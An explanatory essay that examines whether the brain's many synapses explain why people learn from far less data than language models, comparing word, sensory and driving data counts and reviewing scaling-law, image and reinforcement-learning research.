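# Does the brain learn from so little data because it has so many synapses?

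## What is the argument from the brain's size?

A learner is more sample efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. People seem to be much more sample efficient than current AI systems. A child learns to speak from the talk at home and at school, while companies train chatbots on a large share of the text on the internet. Perhaps the main reason is the brain's size. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, more than the estimated number of parameters in any current AI model. Large artificial networks also learn more from each example than small ones do.

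The idea is hard to test, partly because nobody has taken a language model with about as many parameters as the brain has synapses and trained it on only as many words as a child encounters.

### Terms

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are called parameters, and training sets their values. The training program gives the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. The standard method for finding these directions is backpropagation, which traces the error backwards through the network.

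A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. Its loss is its average error at this task. Loss falls as the network gets more parameters and as it trains on more text. The fall is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens or the amount of computation.

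A synapse is a connection between two neurons, or nerve cells, whose strength can change with learning. It is the brain's closest equivalent to a parameter. The usual estimate for an adult brain is 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) synapses, though some estimates are as high as 150 trillion.

### The premises, and two versions of the conclusion

With those terms the argument goes as follows.

1. People reach adult competence, above all in language, from far less data than language models need.
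2. Among artificial networks that learn in the same way, the larger ones need less data to reach a given level of performance.
3. The human brain has many more adjustable connections than any current model.
4. So size explains much of the difference between people and models, and there is no need to suppose that the brain has a superior learning algorithm.

The second premise has the firmest support of the three: loss falls more steeply for larger models as they process more data. The first premise has critics, though it looks obvious. On a panel at CBMM, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, one speaker complained that people used to compare a network that starts from nothing with an MIT undergraduate, who doesn't start from nothing. The third premise is safe as a count of connections, but it helps the argument only if a synapse functions roughly like a parameter.

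Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. The last step also assumes that the trend in artificial networks continues well past the sizes anyone has measured, and that the brain learns enough like an artificial network to follow the same trend.

The word "much" in the conclusion also covers two different claims. The strong version is that size explains nearly all of the difference. Taken literally, this predicts that a network with 100 trillion parameters, trained by present methods on about as much language as a child hears, would become roughly as good with language as the child. The weak version is that size explains a useful part of the difference. For example, it might cut the data requirement severalfold, while other causes explain the rest.

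Evidence that larger networks learn more per example supports the weak version, but it supports the strong version only if the effect of size is about as large as the gap. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the gap is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. He calculates from a published scaling law that even unlimited size would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

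### Synapses per second of life

Size seems like a possible explanation because the brain has far more synapses than a life has seconds. A life of 70 years lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 45,000 for every second lived. For the 18 years to adulthood alone, the figure is about 175,000.

Language models, by contrast, have more training data than parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI assembled about 500 billion tokens of text for it, or nearly three per parameter. Later models have even more data per parameter. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter.

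People disagree about how many tokens a second of life is worth, but the number would have to be very high to overturn the contrast. At a thousand tokens a second, a person would still have about 45 synapses for each token.

Different constraints could plausibly explain why the two ended up so far apart. Engineers have had plenty of text but limited computing power. Each extra parameter adds computation for every token, so with a fixed amount of computation it is often better to train a smaller network on more text. An animal's lifespan limits its experience, but it can grow more connections if it can find the food to run them. If extra connections do make up for missing data, we would expect evolution to produce a large brain.

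The ratio is only suggestive. It would be the same if the brain needed thousands of synapses to do the work of one parameter, or if most synapses served some purpose other than learning from scarce data.

### From puzzle to explanation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has often discussed this arithmetic and has drawn different conclusions from it at different times.

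Traditional statistics advises against a model with more parameters than data, because such a model can memorise its examples, including their accidental features, and then fail on new ones. The brain's surplus of connections seems to carry this risk. In an interview in O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton mentions a theory of how the brain might avoid it. Neurons communicate in spikes, which may be useful because they are noisy. Noise makes exact memorising harder, so on this theory the brain can use a much bigger network than its data would otherwise justify. Hinton adds that nobody knows whether the theory is right.

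By 2020 Hinton was treating the surplus as something people had and AI had yet to match. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he called GPT-3 a thousand times smaller than the brain and said that the field needed both a massive increase in scale and many conceptual breakthroughs. He said that neural networks cope surprisingly well with little data and huge numbers of parameters, "but people are even better". This remark is in tension with the strong version, since it gives people an advantage even in the conditions that suit large networks.

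Hinton also tested the brain's ratio of synapses to examples on an artificial network, as he explained in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He counted each fixation of the eyes as one training example. A person makes perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each. He then trained a network with the same ratio of parameters to examples on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the network had about half a billion parameters. By the old statistical rule it should have done badly, but it worked. His explanation was that the network very quickly stops making errors on the training images and, with nothing left to correct, stops changing before the training does much harm.

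This result shows that a network with a brain-like surplus of parameters can still learn something general. The argument from size also needs the surplus to let the network learn from fewer images than a smaller network would need, which the result does not show. Recognising ten digits is also much simpler than learning a language.

Hinton later reversed the comparison, suggesting that chatbots have a better way than the brain of getting knowledge into their connections. He told the broadcaster Scott Pelley, in an exchange reproduced in Digital Scholarship, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person.

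So people have used the same two numbers both to explain why humans learn from so little data and to argue that machines learn better. These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns how much a learner gets from each example, while the second concerns how much it stores in each connection. A small network trained on trillions of tokens could easily store a lot in each connection while learning little from each example.

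### Gwern's proposal

The fullest argument from the brain's size is in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. He published it in June 2026, though much of the text dates from 2024, and he labels it speculative.

Gwern notes that a language model can often recite a page after seeing it once in training, yet still make a baffling mistake on a simple problem. People forget nearly everything they read and know far less, but they cope much better with cases unlike any they have met before. He suspects that too much memorising gets in the way of abstraction, and that language models and brains are at opposite ends of this trade-off.

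His explanation is roughly that ordinary training takes a network to the nearest set of parameter values that predicts its data well. That solution tends to combine memorised fragments with statistical shortcuts, but because it predicts the data, training does little to move the network away from it. A better solution, one that captures the rule behind the examples, may be far from it in parameter values. A small network would need an enormous amount of data to get there. A very large network has many more smooth routes between solutions, so with the right training it might reach the better one with little data.

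The large network would also need to be pushed out of the solution it has found. Gwern proposes to do this by varying the learning rate, which is the size of the change that each training step makes. High rates throw the network out, which is the "catapulting" of the title, and low rates let it settle into a new solution. Strong regularisation, meaning any constraint that discourages memorising, would keep it from learning the text by heart.

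Gwern's main precedent is grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning a simple arithmetic task. The network memorises its training problems but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same problems, it sometimes starts to get the new ones right too. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters a little at each step, makes this more likely. No one knows whether anything similar happens in a large language model, and Gwern admits that putting one through the whole process by ordinary means would be impossibly expensive.

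The recipe is to build a deep, narrow network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and train it on only about 100 million words. The text would be filtered hard for quality and variety, and the network would go over it several times if necessary. This is more extreme than the brain by the measure used in the previous sections.

| Learner | Adjustable connections | Units of experience | Connections per unit |
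|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 70 years | 100 trillion | 2.2 billion seconds | about 45,000 |
| Person, by Hinton's count | 100 trillion | 10 billion eye fixations | about 10,000 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 500 billion tokens | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 0.03 |
| Gwern's proposed network, at its larger size | 100 trillion | about 130 million tokens | about 750,000 |

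Gwern gets his figure of 100 trillion parameters by starting with a guess of one trillion for a model at the level of GPT-4. He multiplies that by about a hundred because the networks in grokking experiments are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their task would seem to need. He does not use the brain's synapse count, so the match with it is striking, but the inputs are too rough for the match to carry much weight.

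Gwern's proposal also differs from the bare argument because he does not think that size is enough. He keeps backpropagation and doubts that the brain has a better learning rule, but he thinks size allows another way of training to work. He expects that a giant network trained on so little text with the usual settings would just overfit. He therefore predicts failure for the simplest test of the strong version, which is to enlarge a current model and train it on a child's worth of words.

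Gwern notes that the length of human childhood is awkward for any version of the argument. If large networks learn more from each example, brains as large as ours should learn quickly, yet intelligent animals generally grow up slowly. He answers that catapulting needs a long sequence of steps, with poor results until late in the process, and compares this to the stages and sudden spurts of a child's development.

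He suggests starting with arithmetic, by setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and looking for a training schedule that improves performance on them faster as training scales up, even if average scores get worse for a while. He says there is essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large models, so the central claim is untested.

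### Who thinks what, and what depends on it

Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion parameters of a leading model. From his tenfold limit, he concludes that making the model ten or a hundred times larger would not close the gap in data efficiency, and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". He does not claim to know why. One possibility he favours is that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, but left the learning itself to each lifetime.

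Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from theories of the brain, goes further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same layered structure. He regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The algorithm's design has to fit into a rather small genome, and the same design has produced farming, science and rockets. Since nobody knows how it works, Byrnes concludes that a very different kind of learning algorithm is still to be discovered.

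A middle position, which fits naturally with the weak version, is that size is one of several causes. Adults also bring years of earlier learning to any new task, people can rehearse and plan in their heads, and AI companies have had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. On this view, AI isn't missing anything exotic, but most of the known ways to save data use more computation.

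The clearest practical consequence of the disagreement concerns hardware. If learning like a person takes 100 trillion parameters, storing them would take 50 terabytes of memory, even at four bits each. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, has 24 gigabytes, enough for about 48 billion such parameters. Storing the network would therefore take the memory of about 2,000 of these cards, and training it would take more.

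In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. By 2025 he guessed that about one consumer graphics card would be enough even to train one from scratch. He bases these estimates mostly on his views about what the brain computes, so they don't depend on sample efficiency. But his estimates and the strong version can't both be right unless one parameter can replace a great many synapses.

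If learning of this kind needs huge machines, few organisations can afford it, and a government that wants to monitor them can start with the data centres. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups worldwide could probably train such a system once the method is known, and he expects a register of data centres to help only marginally. Gwern's view is somewhere in between, since he thinks training would be very expensive, mostly because of the trial and error needed to make it work, but expects that engineers could then prune the finished network to make it much smaller and cheaper to run.

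The question may be less urgent for AI companies than it sounds. Patel points out that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can make money even if the model learns from data very inefficiently. He thinks the difficulty lies in jobs, including software engineering, that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data.

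## How much less data do people need than models?

Patel's range for the gap, from a thousandfold to a millionfold, is wide mainly because people disagree about what counts as data. The gap is enormous when measured in words, which are the easiest data to count. It shrinks if everything a child sees also counts, and by some calculations it disappears.

### How many words does a child hear?

The usual estimate of how many words children hear comes from recordings made around Denver between 2006 and 2009. Children from 329 families, aged from two months to four years, wore a recorder in a clothing pocket for one whole day a month, and software counted the words that adults spoke nearby. The average was about 12,700 words in a 12-hour day, or 4.6 million a year, and it hardly changed with age after the first few months. Families varied a great deal, and over four years the difference between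 the most and least talkative 2% would come to about 30 million words.

In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million over twelve years. They round this up to 100 million, which is the text limit in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters.

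The rounding is generous, but the recordings also missed a lot. They stopped at age four, so the figures for the next eight years are extrapolated. The software didn't count speech from television or other children, and a twelve-year-old has also read books. On the other hand, the recordings included adults talking to each other, which may not help a toddler much. Weisleder and Fernald (2013) studied 29 Spanish-learning toddlers and found that toddlers had larger vocabularies when adults spoke to them more, while the amount of overheard speech made no measurable difference. So 100 million could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but models train on so much more text that an error of that size matters little.

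Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives upper and lower bounds on how many words a person has heard or read by age 20. His soft upper limit for speech is a million words a month, or a bit over 200 million by that age. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years might reach 400 million. His lower bound is about 30 million, for someone who hears 100,000 words a month and never reads. Frank notes that even children who hear far less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

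Patel assumes that a child hears or reads 2,000 words per waking hour, which adds up to about 200 million words by adulthood. This is in the middle of Frank's range, so it is a reasonable estimate.

### How many words does a model read?

The 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1 are no longer unusual. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model on 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek, also Chinese, reports 32 and 33 trillion for its two latest models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The highest of these published figures is about 40 trillion, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Not all of that is text, since Meta says it also trained the Llama 4 models on images and video.

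Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and, according to the news site The Decoder, Qwen3.5 on considerably more. Many companies keep their totals secret. Patel estimates that the leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

A token isn't quite a standard unit, because each developer splits text differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, some of which span several words. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with the other tokenizers that the model's developers compared, so this correction is small too.

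DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words. That is 250,000 times the BabyLM figure for what a twelve-year-old has heard, and 125,000 times Patel's figure for an adult. Frank's bounds for a 20-year-old give ratios from about 60,000 for a keen reader to about 800,000 for someone who grew up with little talk and no books.

Older comparisons give smaller ratios because they used older models. Warstadt and colleagues put the ratio at three or four orders of magnitude (a thousand to ten thousand times), and Frank puts it at three to five. GPT-3's 500 billion tokens were only about 1,900 times an adult's lifetime of words. Children's ability to learn language has presumably not changed since 2020, so the more than sixtyfold growth in the ratio since then reflects larger training sets.

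The ratio is seriously flawed as a measure of sample efficiency because it shows how much text companies have chosen to use, which may be far more than a model needs to match a child. Companies wanted models that could do much more than a twelve-year-old can. A model trained on 25 trillion words can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, and some of that text was used to teach it those abilities. If the target is only a child's command of grammar, far less text may be enough. In the BabyLM competition's tests, the best entries, trained on at most 100 million words, beat a model trained on trillions.

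Frank also argues that scores for language models and children are hard to compare, because researchers tend to give models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests set for models despite having encountered far less language. This seems right. The ratio of 125,000 probably overstates the difference in sample efficiency, but nobody has measured by how much.

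A word count also treats all words as equal. The Denver children had about 440 back-and-forth exchanges with adults on an average day, counting babble as a turn. Adults simplify what they say to small children and often talk about things the child can see. Frank thinks such conversation could be one reason children need less language than models, along with innate knowledge and what they learn through their senses.

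### Counting what a child sees

The best-known attempt to count the senses comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he presented it at Harvard in 2024. He compared a four-year-old's visual input with the text used to train a large language model:

- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun allowed 10 bytes a second for each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Multiplying these gives about 1.15 petabytes (1,150 terabytes).
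- A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes.

By these numbers, the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model. The human advantage in sample efficiency would then be an illusion that comes from counting only words.

But LeCun's figure for each fibre is too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them natural scenes, and worked out how much information each type of cell sent towards the brain. Scaling up to the human eye, which has roughly a million fibres, they estimated that it sends about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, while LeCun's figure is 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second. The two eyes see mostly the same thing, so the second adds much less information than the first. If it adds 20%, which is a guess, the total is 12 million bits a second.

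A four-year-old's visual input then comes to about 86 terabytes. Training sets have also grown since LeCun's estimate, and 33 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each take up 66 terabytes. By this count, the four-year-old and the model have received almost the same amount of data.

By age 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives 300 terabytes of visual data. This is four to five times the size of the training text at 2 bytes per token. Two bytes is the space needed to store a token, but a token carries less information than that because text is partly predictable. At a more realistic 4 bits per token, the training set holds about 17 terabytes of information, and the child has received 18 times as much. The child has therefore received roughly ten times as much data as the model, depending on how one measures the text.

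### Why raw bits mislead

The language in this comparison is a tiny part of the data a child takes in. The BabyLM collection of 98 million words takes up 240 megabytes when compressed, and the visual data a child has received by age 12 is more than a million times larger. Children still learn a lot from talk, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

Most visual bits repeat something the child already knows. A toddler looking round the kitchen receives millions of bits every second, but the kitchen is the same as it was yesterday. The retina removes some repetition before sending its signal, and the estimate from Koch and colleagues accounts for that, but not for the sameness of a room from one hour to the next. Other bits are new but useless, like the exact pattern of leaves on a lawn. Text contains waste too, but people wrote most of it to tell somebody something.

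Patel instead measures sensory input in tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, the model's 33 trillion tokens are about 330 times as many. The person's total then works out to about 300 tokens per waking second, roughly what some AI models use to represent one still image. The retinal estimate, converted at 4 bits per token, gives 3 million tokens per second, about ten thousand times as many. No experiment has settled which estimate is closer.

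Some models now train on pictures and video as well as text, and a full count of their training data would include those bits. Few developers publish enough detail for anyone to make that count.

### People who cannot see or hear

Patel and Byrnes both argue that people born blind lack knowledge that only sight can give, but are otherwise as intelligent as anyone else. Neither cites studies, but the broad claim is hard to dispute, since people blind from birth learn to speak fluently and work as lawyers and scientists. This suggests that human intelligence doesn't depend on hundreds of terabytes of visual data.

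Byrnes guesses, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most about 3 terabytes through the other senses. The model's text is then 5 to 20 times larger than the blind child's data, though smaller than a sighted child's. So children and models receive similar amounts of data only if we count vision, which people can evidently learn without.

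This doesn't show that the senses contribute nothing. A blind child still handles objects, moves through rooms, hears where voices come from and finds out that a dropped cup breaks. Touch and hearing also provide much of what sight does, such as the shapes of things and the fact that they persist. Losing one of several overlapping sources may do little harm even if losing them all would be disastrous, and a language model trained only on text has none of them.

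Deafblindness comes closer to that condition, but the evidence is thin. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn language through finger-spelling when she was nearly seven, and later earned a university degree. But she had seen and heard normally for those first 19 months, and she never lost touch, smell or movement. Many people who are deafblind from birth have some remaining sight or hearing, and many have other disabilities, whose effects are difficult to separate from those of missing data.

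Patel makes a similar but less convincing argument about language. He says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, yet are fully intelligent. But a deaf child whose family signs fluently is surrounded by language much as a hearing child is. Deaf children who get no usable language early in life often have lasting difficulties with it, which suggests that some minimum of linguistic data matters a good deal even for a human brain.

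### Learning to drive

Driving seems to give a cleaner comparison because the person and the machine do the same job. A teenager needs perhaps 20 to 30 hours of practice. By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is nearly 7 million hours, more than 200,000 times the teenager's, and Tesla's is over 300 million hours.

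These are miles driven, not data used in training. Tesla trains on a selection of what its customers' cameras record, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The companies are also aiming at a higher standard than a new driver meets. New drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, and a company with thousands of driverless cars on the road can't accept that crash rate. Many of the extra miles go towards situations that a learner may not meet for years.

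The teenager, however, already knows a great deal before learning to drive. A sixteen-year-old has had about 80,000 waking hours to learn how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do, and has spent some of them in the passenger seat. If all of those hours count as training data, the gap in data shrinks to about 80 times for Waymo and about 4,000 times for Tesla. Patel accepts this objection but says that a gap of three or four orders of magnitude remains, which fits Tesla's mileage better than Waymo's.

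Byrnes thinks the objection misses the point. Suppose an AI first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours at the wheel. He argues that no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive this way. If one could, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

One reply is that the network in a car is much smaller than the brain. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most about 32 billion four-bit parameters if it held nothing else. The brain has about 3,000 times that many synapses. If small networks need more examples, some of the mileage is needed because the network has to fit on the car's computer.

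A weakness of that reply is that the memory limit applies to the car, not to the data centre where the training happens. If a giant network could learn to drive from a few thousand hours, a company could train one and then teach a small network to copy it. Byrnes rejects the idea that size is the only obstacle. But nobody has given a network as large as the brain the childhood he imagines, so we can't tell from the driving figures whether such a network would need fewer miles.

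Prior experience also fails to remove the gap in skills other than driving. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own. Even after a language model has been trained on most of the internet, teaching it to solve problems by trial and error may take hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, where a student would make one or two. There are exceptions, such as when a trained model is given the manual for unfamiliar software. It can often use the software correctly after one reading, provided the manual stays in its input.

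Word counts are the most useful for the argument about brain size because they compare the same kind of data for people and models. Models train on roughly a hundred thousand times as many words as people learn from. This doesn't adjust for how much more the models know or for the help that children get from their senses. The table gives each count, using 33 trillion tokens for the model and Waymo's mileage for driving.

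| What counts as data | Person | Model or fleet | Machine's data divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 20, little talk and no reading | 30 million | 25 trillion | about 800,000 |
| Words by age 12 | 100 million | 25 trillion | 250,000 |
| Driving practice only | 20 to 30 hours | 7 million hours | 200,000 to 350,000 |
| Words by adulthood | 200 million | 25 trillion | 125,000 |
| Words by age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 25 trillion | about 60,000 |
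| All the senses by adulthood, in tokens | about 100 billion | 33 trillion | about 330 |
| Driving practice plus 16 years of waking life | 80,000 hours | 7 million hours | about 80 |
| Senses other than sight by age 12, in bits | 3 terabytes | 17 to 66 terabytes | 5 to 20 |
| Sight by age 4, in bits | 86 terabytes | 66 terabytes | 0.8 |
| Sight by age 12, in bits | 300 terabytes | 17 to 66 terabytes | 0.05 to 0.2 |

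## Do larger networks learn more from each example?

Researchers have repeatedly found since 2020 that larger networks trained to predict text learn more from each token. The larger network needs far less text to match the smaller one when the smaller one is barely big enough for the task, and modestly less otherwise. Image recognition shows a similar pattern, but networks that learn from reward often get worse with size unless their training changes too.

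### Loss against tokens

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020). They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They didn't count the parameters that store the vocabulary, because the trends were clearer without them.

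The basic graph shows tokens processed on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis. Each network's loss falls steeply at first, then more slowly. A horizontal line drawn at any chosen loss crosses two networks' curves at the number of tokens each had processed to reach that loss. The ratio between those two numbers is the data saving.

According to the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the curves, a network with 100 million parameters needs about 19 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0, while one with a billion parameters needs about 4 billion. Making the network ten times larger therefore cuts the data it needs nearly fivefold. The loss of a network with 10 million parameters levels off at about 3.3, so no amount of data would bring it down to 3.0.

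A small network can therefore have a higher loss than a larger one for two reasons, which *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) defines separately. It may need more data to match the larger network's loss, or it may be too small to match it with any amount of data. It only makes sense to say how much data the larger network saves if the small one can match its loss.

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues report that a very large network is almost 100 times as sample-efficient as the smallest network that can reach the same loss. The effect is real, but much of its size comes from the choice of baseline. The smallest network's loss curve is almost flat by the time it reaches that loss, so the last bit of progress takes very many tokens.

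A slightly larger network avoids most of that waste. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that if one network is trained to within 2% of the lowest loss it could ever reach, a network 2.7 times as large can reach the same loss with about 13% of the training steps and text. Making the network another 2.2 times as large reduces the steps by only a further 45%. How much a model with trillions of parameters would gain from more of them depends on how close it is to its own limit.

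### How the wrong learning rate hides the effect

Larger networks don't automatically do better, because settings that suit a small network can make a large one train badly. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains why and shows how large networks perform with the right settings.

In a wide layer, each neuron adds up signals arriving through many connections. A training step shifts all of those connections in the direction that reduces the error, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If a layer is 100 times wider and each shift is the same size, the total change in the neuron's input can be about 100 times larger, and the network overshoots.

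Adjusting the learning rate and the starting values separately for each type of layer prevents the overshoot and lets every part of the network learn at a similar pace. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network also prevents the overshoot, but it slows down parts that didn't have the problem. The numbers that represent each word, for example, change by about the same amount per step whatever the network's width, so at a very low learning rate they hardly change at all.

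A larger network can seem worse than a smaller one if both are trained at the learning rate that suits the smaller one. *Tensor Programs V* describes an experiment in which a simple network was widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer and trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With conventional settings, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten as the network widened. The rate that was best for the smallest network made the largest one perform terribly or fail to train at all.

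The main test trained four-layer networks in the style of GPT-3 on GPT-3's data, at widths from 256 to 32,768. With properly scaled settings, the wider networks matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period around 100 million tokens. Each width had only one run, so that exception may be noise.

The number of parameters in such a network grows with the square of its width, so the networks ranged from roughly 3 million to 50 billion parameters. The largest was over 30 times the size of Kaplan and colleagues' largest. The result is strong evidence that width helps, but it doesn't quantify how much data the wider networks saved.

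Good settings can matter as much as a large increase in size. In another test, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter version when it used settings found on a 40-million-parameter network. The settings may not account for all of the improvement, because the new model also used a different method of tracking word positions and more precise arithmetic. Still, comparing networks of different sizes means little unless each has settings that suit it.

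According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), carrying learning rates over from a small network to a larger one works mainly in the early stages of a long training run, unless engineers also adjust the weight decay.

### More recent language models

Average loss also changed smoothly with model size and data in newer, larger experiments. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, reports this pattern across more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens, but the networks learned to predict particular tokens in short bursts.

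The pattern also holds for the notation chemists use to write molecules. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compares networks of seven sizes, each trained for four passes over the same 42 billion tokens. The larger networks had lower loss throughout, but lower loss didn't always lead to better results when the networks were then applied to practical chemistry problems. This matters for the comparison with people because we care about competence, and loss is only a rough guide to it.

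The networks in these experiments were all far smaller than the brain. Even the 50-billion-parameter network in *Tensor Programs V* had only about one parameter for every 2,000 synapses in the brain.

### Images

In image recognition, researchers usually train every network on the same set of pictures. If a larger network then recognises new pictures more accurately, it has learned more from the same data.

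In *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) tested the effect of network size using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made a standard network four times as wide, which increased its parameters about 15 times, from 11.7 million to 180.6 million. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 68.0% to 71.9%, a clear improvement but a small one for so many more parameters.

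They then widened the network without adding parameters, by removing connections at random. At nearly three times the original width, this sparse network reached 70.7% with the original 11.7 million parameters. An ordinary network of the same width had 90.7 million parameters and did only slightly better, at 70.9%. Widening the sparse network further didn't help, because it became difficult to train with so few connections per neuron.

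So most of the benefit in this experiment came from having more neurons, and the extra connections added little. This weakens the argument that the brain learns from little data because it has so many synapses. The brain also has many neurons, so it might still benefit from its size, but the number of synapses may not be the best measure of that benefit.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that tries actions and learns from the rewards. The agent produces its own training data, which changes as the agent improves. People learn many things in roughly this way, so it would be a serious limitation if size helped only with prediction.

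A common test of sample efficiency gives an agent about two hours of practice at each of 26 Atari video games, the same amount as a professional human tester had. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, found that simply enlarging the network usually lowered the scores. One earlier agent did best at its original width or twice that width, and did worse when it was made wider still.

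Their own agent improved as its network was widened to four times the original width, and it did about as well at eight times. Its typical score was above the human level. To get these results, they had to add weight decay and partly reset the network at regular intervals, which kept its first few games from having too much influence on what it learned later. The new agent needed about a fifth as much play as the earlier one to reach human level, but we can't attribute that saving to size because it comes from all the changes together.

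A larger network had a more straightforward benefit for Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings and then practises in the situations it predicts. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained six versions with 12 million to 400 million parameters in two game-like environments, keeping the other settings the same. The larger versions scored higher and needed less play to learn.

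Dreamer's performance depends mostly on learning to predict, and much less on rewards. This makes it more like a language model than most game-playing agents are, which may be why it benefits so reliably from size.

Agents without this kind of training are still hard to enlarge. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes worse performance with added parameters as a continuing problem. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that learned from screen images got worse as its network got deeper, and much worse when the network got both deeper and wider. Changing the architecture reversed this.

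Google DeepMind's *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) has since found regular trends for a more basic type of agent. It looked for the best network size for each computing budget in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. With ten times the computation, the best network was about 2.7 times as large and played for nearly four times as long. These trends show how to divide a computing budget between network size and playing time, but they don't show how to learn from less data.

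In Craftax, the best network size also fell for a while as the budget rose. The researchers link this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task delays learning another. They doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

The results from learning by reward therefore support the argument from brain size less strongly. A larger network can learn from less play, but usually only after someone has found a way to keep its training stable. If the brain gets the same benefit, it must have its own way of keeping learning stable.

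### Memorising a text

Larger language models also memorise a passage after fewer repetitions. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) trained networks of different sizes repeatedly on the same Wikipedia articles. The larger ones needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the text, although they were slower at the very beginning.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested whether larger models remember more of their training text or are just better at guessing what comes next. It compared two families of similar-sized models, only one of which had trained on the test passages. In the family that had, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages that the model could complete by 19 percentage points. The other family didn't show the same pattern, so the larger models must have been remembering the passages.

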